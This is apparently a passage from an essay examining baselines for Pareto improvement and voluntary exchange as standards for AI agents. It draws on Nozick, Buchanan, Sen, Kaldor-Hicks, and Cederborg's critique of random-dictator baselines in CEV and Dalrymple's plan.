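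In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Scott Anderson observes that most philosophers since Nozick have explained coercion by how the target's situation changes, which requires a baseline. He contrasts this with accounts that focus on the person doing the coercing. The choice between these accounts hardly matters for a robber with a gun, since everyone agrees that he coerces his victim. It matters much more for a company whose AI has run a hospital's records for free for ten years, and which now says it will stop unless the hospital hands over its patients' data. If continued service is the baseline, the company is threatening the hospital, but if the service was always a favour, it is making an offer. A designer who wants AI agents to make offers but never threats has to settle cases like this beforehand.

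### Nozick's and Gauthier's provisos

A designer who prefers a rightful baseline needs an account of who has a right to what. Nozick gave one in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the moral rights he describes exist before any social contract and limit what individuals and governments may do. Ownership is harder to justify this way, because every piece of land was once unowned, and whoever fenced it off stopped other people from using it.

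Nozick's answer adapts a condition, known as a proviso, from the English philosopher John Locke. People may turn unowned things into property as long as others end up no worse off than if the things had stayed open to everyone. If every waterhole in a desert dries up except one, its owner therefore can't charge whatever he likes. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, because the patients are no worse off than if she had never made it. Nozick also said that competing with a seller doesn't worsen the seller's situation in the way the proviso forbids, so he would reject Clara's complaint.

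Nozick's proviso requires that private ownership leave no one worse off than they would be if nobody owned anything. This baseline is very low, since most people would be extremely poor in such a world. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with no ownership at all. In a case like Cohen's, two people graze animals on common land and get 100 each. One of them fences off all of it, organises the work better, and raises the total to 300. He pays the other 101 and keeps 199. The proviso allows this because 101 is more than 100. But the second person could just as well have done the fencing and kept the 199, or they could have owned the land together and taken 150 each.

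The objection becomes more serious with advanced AI. Nobody benefits from asteroid metals today. Under Nozick's test, a company whose AI systems mined them first would probably owe the rest of humanity nothing, because nobody would be worse off than if the metals had been left there.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier instead compares a person's situation with what it would have been if the other party had been absent. He wanted to show that rational bargainers would accept moral limits, and he needed a starting point for their bargain that didn't reward force. His proviso forbids people from bettering their own situation by worsening someone else's by this measure, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The man in the boat doesn't worsen the swimmer's situation by rowing past, because the swimmer would be drowning even if he weren't there, but he would have worsened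 it if he had pushed the swimmer in.

Gauthier illustrated the need for such a limit with masters who find it expensive to keep slaves by force. They offer to free the slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would gain compared with slavery, since the masters would save on guards and the slaves would no longer be whipped. Gauthier argued that the former slaves would have no reason to keep such a bargain once the coercion ended, so rational people would comply only with agreements that started from a position free of coercion. The argument's strength is that it gives even a selfish master a reason to care about the baseline, but it is weaker if the masters can resume the coercion whenever they like.

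### Starting from where we are

The economist James Buchanan defended the opposite view in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He imagined people without any law, who divide their time between producing, stealing and guarding goods. Eventually they reach a rough balance in which the strong have more. Everyone can then gain by agreeing to stop fighting and to recognise each other's property, and the terms will reflect that balance.

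Buchanan argued that any change has to begin from the situation people are actually in, and that they disagree about which other situation would be fair. He didn't claim that the existing distribution is fair. In his view, someone who insists on a different starting point puts their own values above those of the people who disagree. He also held that agreement is the only evidence that a change benefits everybody, and that people can only agree to changes from their current situation.

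Buchanan's view suits the proposal for AI well because the status quo is the one baseline that nobody has to derive from a theory of justice. It is also a practical choice, because governments and companies that stand to lose what they now hold may fight to keep it.

Using the status quo as the baseline protects whatever people hold, however they got it. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the slave owners and gave the enslaved people nothing. With 1832 as the baseline, a Pareto improvement required compensating the owners, because abolition would otherwise have left them worse off (leaving aside the taxpayers who funded the compensation). Most people today would say that if anyone deserved compensation, it was the enslaved people, who had worked for nothing.

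Nozick couldn't accept Buchanan's starting point either. He held that people are entitled to their holdings only if they got them justly, and that past injustices call for rectification. But nobody can work out who would own what today if no one had ever stolen land or enslaved people, and most people now alive would never have been born. Using present holdings as the baseline avoids that calculation but preserves the effects of past wrongs. Buchanan has the better argument about where negotiations have to begin, but it doesn't follow that others must compensate a person who loses something unjustly gained. An AI system that rejected any change causing such a loss would favor whoever held the most when it began operating.

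### Who sets the default rights?

The bargaining agents that Krier proposes face the same problem on a small scale. Before two agents can bargain about noise or smoke, they need to know whether one person has a right to make it or the other has a right to be free of it. Krier concedes that even when bargaining is easy, the deal may depend on who starts with the right.

Suppose a factory would gain $2,000 by releasing smoke over a poor farmer's land. If the farmer has a right to clean air, he might refuse to give it up for less than $5,000, so the air stays clean. If the factory has a right to pollute, the farmer would have to pay it not to, and he can raise only $500, so the factory releases the smoke. Both results are Pareto-efficient, and neither side has coerced the other. Who holds the right at the start determines whether there is smoke, as well as who would have to pay whom.

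Krier gives two reasons for gaps like the one between $5,000 and $500. One is wealth, since people can't bid money they don't have. Poverty can also lower the price a seller asks, so a farmer who owns the right but badly needs cash may sell it cheaply to a rich factory. The other reason is the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand much more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct for this tendency or represent it faithfully. An agent that treated the farmer's $5,000 as a bias and replaced it with $1,000 would sell his clean air at a price he would have refused.

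Krier argues that centuries of court decisions have already defined many of the initial rights and are the right place to start. Where those rights need to change, he thinks democratic politics should change them. He adds that political systems have become slow and captured by special interests, and he hopes AI agents will improve them by conveying what citizens want in more detail than an occasional vote can.

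This is more attractive than Buchanan's position, because a legislature can change an unjust right without the consent of everyone who profits from it. But the baseline then depends on a majority vote rather than on voluntary exchange. Existing law also leaves many gaps that matter for AI. Courts have had very little time to decide what a company owes Clara for learning from her translations, compared with the centuries they have had to decide who may block a neighbour's stream.

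### A lottery over whose wishes the AI obeys

Some writers have looked for a baseline that doesn't favour anyone's present holdings. One candidate is a hypothetical lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator and telling a very powerful AI what to do. They use the lottery to work out what each person could expect without an agreement, then look for an outcome that everyone prefers to that.

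The best-known version is in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that a superintelligent AI following CEV would do what people would want it to do if they knew more, could consider more arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that they would then agree. For cases where they wouldn't agree, the page draws on a "parliamentary model" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested for a single person torn between moral theories. In "Parliamentarian CEV", each human being has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI will do. The vote isn't actually settled by a random draw, but the delegates have to negotiate as though it would be.

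The pretence of a lottery is meant to protect minorities. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Thomas Cederborg considers a majority of 51% who would mildly enjoy seeing a powerful AI hurt the other 49%. The AI hurts the minority if the majority always wins, but if the delegates believe that the minority has a 49% chance of deciding everything, the majority has good reason to leave the minority alone.

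Cederborg had found the flaw in this two years earlier, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). Take a group of 100 people, with life without the AI set at 0. If any of 99 ordinary people became dictator, everyone would get 10. The remaining person is a fanatic who thinks that the others are heretics and deserve to suffer, and as dictator he would give each of them −10,000. An ordinary person's expected result from the lottery is

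0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = 9.9 − 100 = −90.1.

Compared with this baseline, a certain outcome of −90 is an improvement for the 99, although it is far worse for them than having no AI. The fanatic also has to gain. If he would accept a certain −50 for the heretics in place of his 1% chance of −10,000, every punishment from −50 down to −90 leaves all 100 people better off than the lottery by their own preferences. The delegates can agree on one of these punishments without any cheating or misunderstanding.

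The fanatic gains power by being cruel. If he wanted to give the others only −500, their baseline would be 4.9 and he could extract little. At −100,000, it would be −990.1. The number of fanatics needed to push the baseline below 0 depends on how much worse than 0 an AI could make a person's life. One fanatic in 100 is enough if the threatened harm exceeds 990, and one in a million is enough if it exceeds about 10 million. Cederborg thinks a clever enough AI could always devise something worse, so a tiny group would be enough. If there is a limit to how bad a life can be by a person's own standards, a small enough group can't push the baseline below 0, but it would be reckless to rely on such a limit when building a superintelligent AI.

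Yudkowsky accepted the criticism. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, he imagined that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. An ordinary person's expected value is then 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the 1% can demand the entire future in return for not creating the hell. He concluded that nobody should use the random dictator as a baseline for negotiation.

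Cederborg raised the same objection to Dalrymple's plan. *A list of core AI safety problems* says that people who propose to transform the world with AI are obliged to come as close as they can to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". Dalrymple would look for these improvements by searching for a Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, and he names the random dictator as that point. Read literally, his plan has the same flaw as Parliamentarian CEV.

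A reply under the post, apparently by Dalrymple, clarifies that the random dictator may choose only among Pareto improvements over a world with no superintelligence. The fanatic therefore can't order anyone's punishment, because that would leave the victims worse off than if nobody had built the AI. The figure of −90.1 applies to Parliamentarian CEV and to the plan as first written, but not to the plan as clarified. A later funding call for the *Safeguarded AI* programme still lists how to choose a bargaining solution for people with irreconcilable goals as an open problem. Cederborg agreed that the clarified plan was importantly different, but objected that with billions of people there might be no Pareto improvements over the no-superintelligence baseline.

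## What happens when every option leaves someone worse off?

Cederborg's doubt about billions of people rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose a change to the world economy has a one-in-a-million chance of hurting any given person. With eight billion people, it will hurt about 8,000, so it won't be a Pareto improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) note that strict Pareto improvements are very hard to find once we count every individual, since even an ordinary innovation usually hurts a competitor. They suggest looking at broad groups such as workers and entrepreneurs. That is sensible for economic policy, but individual workers, such as Clara the translator, can still lose when workers gain as a group.

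Suppose an AI system discovers a cheap cure for a disease, and the company that sells the existing treatment will lose most of its income. The company's shareholders are worse off if the system releases the cure, and the patients are worse off if it doesn't. Neither option is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the standard doesn't rank them, and the same is true of the options in most large decisions about AI.

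### When everyone has a veto

An AI agent still has to do something when its standard doesn't rank the options. If it may make only those changes that are Pareto improvements on the present, it will withhold the cure. The lack of a ranking has then become a rule in favour of the status quo, and the shareholders get their way without having to give a reason. (A rule of voluntary exchange would let the agent sell the cure to willing patients, because the shareholders aren't parties to those sales. Whether outsiders' losses should count is a separate question.)

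The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell faced this problem in 1896, when he asked how a parliament could tax people only for things they thought were worth the money. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, he started with a parliament that mirrors the population and decides unanimously, so nobody has to pay for something they don't want. He then relaxed unanimity to three quarters or seven eighths of the votes, and recognised that this was a trade-off.

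In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat the Pareto standard and unanimity as two versions of one rule, because only everyone's agreement shows that nobody expects to lose. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that any weaker rule lets a majority harm a minority, much as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours. If reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always want unanimity, since the winners could pay the losers enough to get their agreement.

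Reaching agreement is hard, though, and the next chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why. Suppose 100 households would each gain $100 from a flood wall that all of them must approve. Each household's consent is then worth the whole $10,000 to the group, so each has a reason to pretend that it doesn't much want the wall and to ask for a payment. If three of them hold out for $4,000 each, their demands exceed the total gain and the wall isn't built. If only 80 households have to agree, the others can go ahead without those three, who gain nothing by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock mention towns where a fifth of the nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting 80% of owners to agree is much easier than getting all of them to agree.

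Krier's bargaining agents would make negotiations easier but wouldn't remove the incentive to hold out. A loyal agent would calculate that its user's consent was worth $10,000, and it could wait for months without getting tired.

Buchanan and Tullock's solution is to have people choose a voting rule before they know which votes they will lose. Everyone might then agree to decide later questions by less than unanimity. This works well for a town that will make hundreds of decisions, because each resident can expect to win some and lose some. It works less well for AI, because Clara already knows that she is a translator, and if AI takes over most paid work, the later votes she was supposed to win may never happen.

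The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), went further. He argued that if a change really hurt no one, no one would oppose it, and people would have made it already. If they haven't, then either someone expects to lose, or people don't know about the change or can't organise it. Economists tend to treat ignorance and costly bargaining as inefficiencies that a society could simply clear away. Calabresi replied that they are real costs, like friction in an engine. Every society is therefore already Pareto-efficient given what it knows and can do, and nobody can use the standard to criticise existing arrangements, however unjust they are. His list of likely objectors includes people who want to keep a bargaining chip, and people who envy or disapprove of the winners. (Whether disapproval should give anyone a veto is another question.)

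Calabresi's conclusion is close to being true by definition, because he counts any delay in agreeing as a further loss. It is also less discouraging for AI than it sounds, since he accepts that new knowledge and easier bargaining can make new unanimous changes possible, and AI may well provide both. But he would also ask who loses when bargaining becomes easier. If legal work becomes as cheap as Krier expects, many lawyers will lose their income, and requiring unanimity would let them veto the change.

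### Could the winners pay the losers?

After Robbins, economists needed a way to recommend policies that hurt someone without comparing people's satisfaction. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, describes the test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks both proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. If repeal was worth, say, £15 million to people who bought bread and cost landowners £10 million, the buyers could have paid the landowners £10 million and kept £5 million. Kaldor thought an economist could recommend repeal on that basis. He said whether anyone should actually pay the landowners was "a political question".

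The test ranks many more options than the Pareto standard does. The cheap cure passes, for instance, if the patients could cover the shareholders' losses. But the test no longer protects anybody from losses. If Ben steals Ana's bicycle, he could pay her the $50 it is worth to her and still be $40 ahead, so the theft passes. As *CBA Generalized* points out, any theft passes if the thief is rich enough. *Welfare Economics* (1987), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, gives a similar example from the economist I. M. D. Little, in which the richest man in England gains £1 billion and each of the million poorest people loses £900. This passes because the losses total £900 million, which is less than his gain.

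The legal scholar Richard Posner defended such changes by arguing that if we know nothing about the winners and losers, we should assume they are alike, and then the larger gain outweighs the smaller loss. Calabresi answered that this works only while the winners and losers are an anonymous A and B. The argument therefore doesn't apply to Little's example, where we know who they are.

In 1941, the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can also contradict itself. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, repeat a simple example from the philosopher Jules Coleman. Call the two goods loaves and cheeses, and let an AI system choose how a village uses its land:

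| | Ana has (loaves, cheeses) | Ben has (loaves, cheeses) |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| State 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |

Ana is better off in state 1 and Ben in state 2. Both like variety, so Ana would rather have (1, 1) than (2, 0), and Ben would rather have (1, 1) than (0, 2).

Suppose the village is in state 1 and the AI considers moving to state 2. Ben would gain a cheese and Ana would lose a loaf. If Ben then gave Ana one cheese, he would have (0, 1), the same as he started with, and she would have (1, 1), which she prefers to her original (2, 0). If he gave her slightly less than a whole cheese, both would gain, so the move passes the test.

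The AI makes the move, and Ben does not compensate Ana. Now it considers moving back. Ana would gain a loaf and Ben would lose a cheese. Ana could then give Ben one loaf, which would leave her with (1, 0), the same as in state 2, and him with (1, 1), which he prefers to (0, 2). Moving back also passes the test.

An AI that followed the test would keep switching the village back and forth, like the stamp collector with circular preferences, even though there is nothing wrong with Ana's or Ben's preferences. This happens because the test compares what people actually have in one state with every way of sharing out the goods in the other. If Ben actually hands over the cheese, the switching stops. Ana then has (1, 1) and Ben has (0, 1), so going back to state 1 would hurt Ana without helping Ben.

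Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. This stops the switching, but in the village neither move qualifies, so the AI again has no ranking.

Just and his colleagues argued in 2012 that people who evaluate real policies needn't worry about reversals, because with fixed production possibilities they require goods that people want less of as they get richer. *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2013) corrected this by showing that reversals can happen with normal goods too, but only if two people's tastes shift in nearly opposite directions as their incomes rise. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe considered this very unlikely, and they are probably right about a government that is deciding whether to build a bridge. An AI that searched through millions of possible changes would come across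 unlikely cases more often.

### Do the winners from AI pay?

Clara can't live on compensation that someone could have paid her. Korinek and Stiglitz make the same distinction when they write about AI: the fact that everyone could be better off doesn't mean that everyone will be. They also set out when the winners could pay:

- If markets work well and moving money between people costs nothing, the winners can always compensate the losers, because the economy produces more than before.
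- If redistribution is costly, it may not be possible. Taxes could reduce output so much that too little is left to make the workers whole.
- If markets work badly, a better technology can make everyone poorer. Farming improved greatly around 1900, and crop prices collapsed. Farmers couldn't afford to move to the cities or to buy what city workers made, so both groups suffered. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression.

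They can't rule out the second case, but they think compensation for AI is probably possible because governments can change patents, competition law and taxes on capital as well as make direct payments.

They also have an argument for people who dislike redistribution. If everyone could have bought insurance before knowing whether they would be a worker or an innovator, most people would have insured themselves against losing their living to a machine, and the innovators would now be paying the displaced workers. No such insurance exists, partly because nobody can write a contract about a technology that hasn't been invented. On this view, taxing the winners does what a complete market would have done. This is a good argument for the tax, but it relies on hypothetical consent, since the innovators never agreed to pay.

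Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out how large the taxes would have to be. In their model, AI can replace some workers, such as translators, while others, such as machine learning engineers, build it. A third group, including doctors and teachers, gains in line with the economy, and they leave it out when they calculate taxes. As AI becomes more productive, the economy grows but the replaceable workers' wages fall. In a simple case, the two remaining groups are equally large and equally important to production, and only the engineers build AI. If everyone starts with a wage of 100, the model's equations give these results:

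| AI productivity | Translator's wage | Engineer's wage | Tax on engineers that keeps translators at 100 | Tax on engineers that makes incomes equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 49.5% |

The fourth column supports Drexler's view that abundance makes it easier to find a deal that hurts nobody. But the tax rises to 25% before it falls, so compensation is hardest to afford early, when translators have already lost half their wages and the economy has grown by only a quarter. If a single company controls AI, its profits are too small at first to cover the translators' losses, so the government has to tax the engineers as well.

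The model assumes that people work just as much no matter how heavily the government taxes them. It also has only one government, but if Clara lives in a country that builds no AI, her government can't tax the engineers who replaced her. Korinek and Stiglitz note that jobs can give people meaning as well as wages, so a translator who receives 100 for doing nothing may still be worse off by her own preferences.

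The recent statements that Jackson and Kanik cite about making the winners pay are proposals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies specifically. In 2026, OpenAI suggested that governments rely more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income and possibly the returns from AI. Clara gets nothing from either proposal until a government acts on it. In 2017, Korinek and Stiglitz gave a reason to expect innovators to resist such taxes. Innovators as a group may be safer if workers share the gains, but each of them contributes only a little to inequality and saves a lot by avoiding tax. As they grow richer, they can also spend more on lobbying. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore consider it rational for workers who don't expect compensation to oppose the technology, as the Luddites opposed textile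 machines in early nineteenth-century England.

### Redistribute first, then trade

A supporter of voluntary exchange can reply that fairness and trade are separate problems, and that society should first give people fair shares and then let them trade freely. The second welfare theorem supports this reply by showing that, under certain conditions, competitive markets can reach almost any Pareto-efficient distribution if society first makes the right lump-sum transfers. These are payments or taxes whose size doesn't depend on anything a person does, so nobody can change theirs by working less.

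Let e be what a person starts with, T the transfer to that person (negative for a tax), y the bundle of goods that society wants the person to end up with, and p the prices. The theorem is that some prices and transfers, with Σ T = 0, make y each person's favourite among all the bundles that cost no more than p·e + T. The government needs to set only each person's spending power, not decide who gets the bread and who gets the cheese.

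The conditions are stricter than those of the first theorem. People must also generally prefer mixtures to extremes, as Ana and Ben do, and production must have no economies of scale. AI fits the last condition badly, because training a model is very expensive and running one more copy is cheap.

Even if all the conditions held, someone would have to choose the transfers. When AI productivity is 100 in Jackson and Kanik's model, a 9% tax on engineers leaves the translator with 100 and the engineer with 910. A 90% tax leaves the translator with 910 and the engineer with 100. Every rate in between makes both better off than they were before AI, and all the results are Pareto-efficient. A society therefore has to choose a rate by judging how much the translator and the engineer ought to have. The Pareto standard was meant to avoid that kind of judgement, although this one requires much less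 than a full theory of the good life, since each person still decides what to do with the money.

Krier would leave such judgements to democratic politics. But majority votes about shares can go round in circles. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara have to divide 100 and each wants as much as possible:

| | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Plan Y | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Plan Z | 20 | 30 | 50 |

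Ana and Clara vote for X over Y, Ana and Ben vote for Y over Z, and Ben and Clara vote for Z over X. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Real legislatures do pass budgets, but they rely on agendas, parties and habits that aren't part of the theorem.

The transfers also show that Pareto improvement and voluntary exchange, which the proposal for AI usually combines, can occur separately. An engineer who pays a 9% tax and keeps 910 is far better off than she was before AI, so AI and the tax together are a Pareto improvement on that baseline. But if she never agreed to the tax, it isn't a voluntary exchange. Without the tax, every deal may be voluntary, but the translator's wage still falls from 100 to 10.

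## Do people's wishes about how others live count?

The engineers and translators in the tax example care only about their own incomes, but most people also have meddlesome preferences, which are preferences about how other people live or fare. They may want their children to marry, murderers to go to prison or strangers to stop eating meat. In a Pareto comparison, each person judges a change by all their preferences, including meddlesome ones, so someone who merely disapproves of the change counts as a loser from it.

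### Sen's paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) started from the idea that some choices are a person's own business. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly should be up to you, even if most of your neighbours feel that you must sleep on your back. Sen showed that a very weak version of this idea can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better for society than another if everyone prefers it.

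His example has one copy of an allegedly pornographic book and two possible readers, Lewd and Prude. Lewd would love to read it, but would be even happier if Prude had to read it instead. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

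Now compare the outcomes in pairs:

1. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd does, so Lewd should decide between them. He would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks higher.
2. "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude does. He would rather not, so "nobody reads it" ranks higher.
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads it" ranks higher.

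Prude reading therefore beats Lewd reading, which beats nobody reading, which beats Prude reading. Whichever outcome the society picks, another ranks above it. The society's ranking is circular, like the stamp collector's preferences, even though Prude's and Lewd's own rankings are consistent.

The problem extends beyond books. Suppose Ana has the right to decide between outcomes w and x, and Ben between y and z. Ana ranks the four outcomes z, w, x, y from best to worst, and Ben ranks them x, y, z, w. Ana's right puts w above x, and Ben's puts y above z. Both prefer x to y and z to w, so the combined ranking is circular, with w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w. By Sen's theorem, no rule can respect the Pareto principle and give at least two people one such right each if people may have any preferences. According to the science site Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung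 has since proved that the conflict can return even when a theory of rights allows for people who understand the same events differently.

An AI agent that made every Pareto improvement it could find, and no other changes, would do badly with Prude and Lewd from either starting point. If Lewd were reading the book, the agent would take it away and make Prude read it. If no one were reading the book, the agent would refuse to give it to Lewd, because that would make Prude worse off.

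The economists Hillinger and Lapham objected that Sen had misunderstood liberalism. They held that there is no general presumption in favour of a person's freedom once that person's choices affect other people's welfare, as Lewd's reading affects Prude's. In his 1971 reply, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen called this version of liberalism an "empty box". It would defend a person's freedom to read a book or wear a dress only as long as nobody objected, and people need that freedom most when somebody does. Sen seems right, because counting disapproval as harm would leave no choice protected from other people's objections.

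### Could Prude and Lewd sign a contract?

Many commentators have suggested that the two men could make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd promises not to. In the philosopher G. A. Cohen's version, which Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes, they agree to this because Lewd would rather corrupt Prude than enjoy the book himself. The deal is then both a Pareto improvement and a voluntary exchange, and it overrides nobody's rights.

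In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen gives several reasons to doubt that this solves the problem. Some contract would improve on any inefficient outcome, so the existence of such a contract doesn't show that people will reach it. Both men also have a reason to cheat, as Anil and Bala do with their pesticide. Whatever the other does, Lewd would rather read the book and Prude would rather not. Someone would have to check that Prude was reading and not just turning the pages. Sen thought a society that sent a policeman to do this in the name of liberty would have an odd idea of liberty.

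Sen's main objection is that the two men may not want the contract. Lewd can wish that Prude would read the book without wishing to bind him to read it, much as someone can think that Ann would be happier if she divorced Jack and still not tell her so. Sen thinks people can generally trade such rights away without asking anyone's permission, but they need a reason to. Pointing out that the contract is the only way to reach an efficient outcome doesn't give them one, because the dispute is about whether efficiency should have priority.

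AI would change the practical part of this argument. Krier's bargaining agents could draft the contract for pennies, and a camera could track Prude's eyes to check whether he was reading. The contract would be much easier to enforce, but enforcing it this way would mean monitoring people in their homes, as Sen's policeman would.

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) defends the contract as a solution. He was also responding to the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who had drawn the opposite conclusion to Sen's. They argued that anyone who values fairness for its own sake must sometimes favour a rule that makes everybody worse off, so we should give up fairness. Chang thinks we can keep both fairness and the Pareto principle if we let people trade away their rights and use fairness only to settle conflicts between people. If everyone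 prefers an outcome, he reasons, nobody would want to invoke a right against it.

The contract is a good answer if designers use voluntary exchange as a constraint on AI agents, because an agent can offer the contract and accept a refusal. If Lewd refuses, he reads the book, and nobody has a complaint, though the outcome is inefficient. But an agent whose goal is Pareto improvement would then have to either impose the outcome both men still prefer or give up on its goal.

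### Would any powerful AI leave everyone better off?

Dalrymple's clarified plan limits a powerful AI to Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. This rules out the fanatic's punishments, but Cederborg replied in the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems* that it also rules out everything else.

His argument needs only two people, whom he calls Bob and Dave in a later discussion. Bob believes that a mind powerful enough to decide the fate of the world has an ethical duty to punish heretics. He would rather have no such AI than one that neglects this duty, no matter what it gives him. Bob considers Dave a heretic, and Dave would not accept punishment in exchange for anything. Dave is worse off than in a world without the AI if it punishes him, and Bob is worse off if it doesn't. So no outcome that includes the AI is a Pareto improvement, whatever the other eight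 billion people want.

Bob is worse off under an AI that leaves Dave unpunished, even though Dave would go unpunished without the AI too, because Bob also cares about who is in charge. Cederborg compares the AI to a witness to a serious crime who could safely call the police and doesn't. Many people would call that witness deeply unethical. Few people feel as strongly as Bob, but the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture has appeared in many religions and centuries, and one person who sincerely holds it is enough to keep such an AI from being a Pareto improvement.

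Cederborg describes another pair, Gregg and Jeff, who both want heretics to suffer but disagree about who the heretics are, so everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them. Anything that improves anyone's life then makes the world worse for Gregg or Jeff. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* concludes more generally that for a large enough group, no action by a powerful AI, including doing nothing, could be a Pareto improvement. The argument doesn't prove this for the real population, because nobody has shown that a real Bob exists and would refuse to give up his position. But a designer who relies on the test has to be confident that nobody like him exists among eight billion people, which is much harder to believe.

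Cederborg warns that leaving uncompromising people out of the count could make things worse. Suppose the test consults only a version of Bob who can be satisfied and thinks half of all people are heretics, and an altruist who cares only about the average quality of life. If everyone's life is worth 10 without the AI, an outcome that raises the non-heretics to 50 and lowers the heretics to 0 has an average of 25. Bob and the altruist both prefer this outcome, so it passes the test.

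### Preferences that can be bought off

One reader offered a counterexample to Cederborg's argument. Nine heretics and one fanatic have a button that makes 20 new cakes. Each heretic cares only about getting cake and not being tortured. The fanatic likes getting cake and likes it when heretics are tortured, but he dislikes a heretic getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself. If they split the cakes equally, he gets 2 and the heretics get 18, so he is 16 worse off. If he takes 11 and each heretic takes 1, he gains 11 − 9 = 2, each heretic gains 1, and nobody is tortured. This split is a Pareto improvement, even with a fanatic in the group.

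The example also shows what the improvement costs. Let k be how much the fanatic minds each cake that a heretic gets, measured in cakes of his own (k is 1 in the example). If there are T cakes and the heretics get H of them in total, the fanatic gains only if T − H is more than kH, which means that

H < T / (1 + k).

With 20 cakes and k = 1, the nine heretics must get fewer than 10 cakes between them. If k is 9, they must get fewer than 2. The more the fanatic hates to see heretics eat, the more cake he must receive to count as better off, so the test rewards his resentment. Abundance helps the heretics, as Drexler would expect. With 20,000 cakes and k = 9, they can have nearly 2,000. But if no amount of cake would make up for a heretic's gain, k is infinite and the heretics get nothing, however many cakes the button makes. Bob's preference about AI is similar, because no amount of compensation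 would make up for violating it.

Deals can also fail when everyone's resentment is limited. Suppose Gregg and Jeff each mind the other's cake exactly as much as they enjoy their own. Each gains only if he gets more than the other, so no division makes one better off without hurting the other. More generally, if Gregg minds Jeff's cake k times as much as he enjoys his own, and Jeff minds Gregg's m times as much, Gregg needs more than k times Jeff's share and Jeff needs more than m times Gregg's. Both can gain only if k × m is less than 1. This condition doesn't depend on the number of cakes, so Drexler's thousandfold growth wouldn't bring rivals who fail to meet it any closer to a deal.

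The reader pointed out that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, which suggests that the gains from trade outweigh most resentment. The reader also quoted less reassuring survey figures. More than 20% of people agreed that they would take a punch to make sure that someone they disliked received two. That implies a k above one half, though many such people could still reach a deal with each other. More than 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Most of these people probably wouldn't go through with it, since agreeing in a survey has no consequences for them. But the result of a test that gives everyone a veto depends on the most extreme person in the population, and we can't learn much about that person from trade between ordinary people.

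The reader eventually accepted that Cederborg's argument works against a baseline with no superintelligence, and suggested comparing outcomes with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. Bob's complaint about the AI's existence would then apply to the baseline too. Cederborg answered with a second Bob, who thinks that an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything, but who objects once it makes its first cake.

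### Would people drop these preferences on reflection?

Bob might change his mind if he knew more and thought for longer, as people do in the hypothetical reflection behind coherent extrapolated volition. The reader first thought he would, since Bob already tolerates unpunished heretics and might find that his idea of heresy makes no sense once he knows how the universe works. The reader later put the chance of Bob changing his mind at only 20%.

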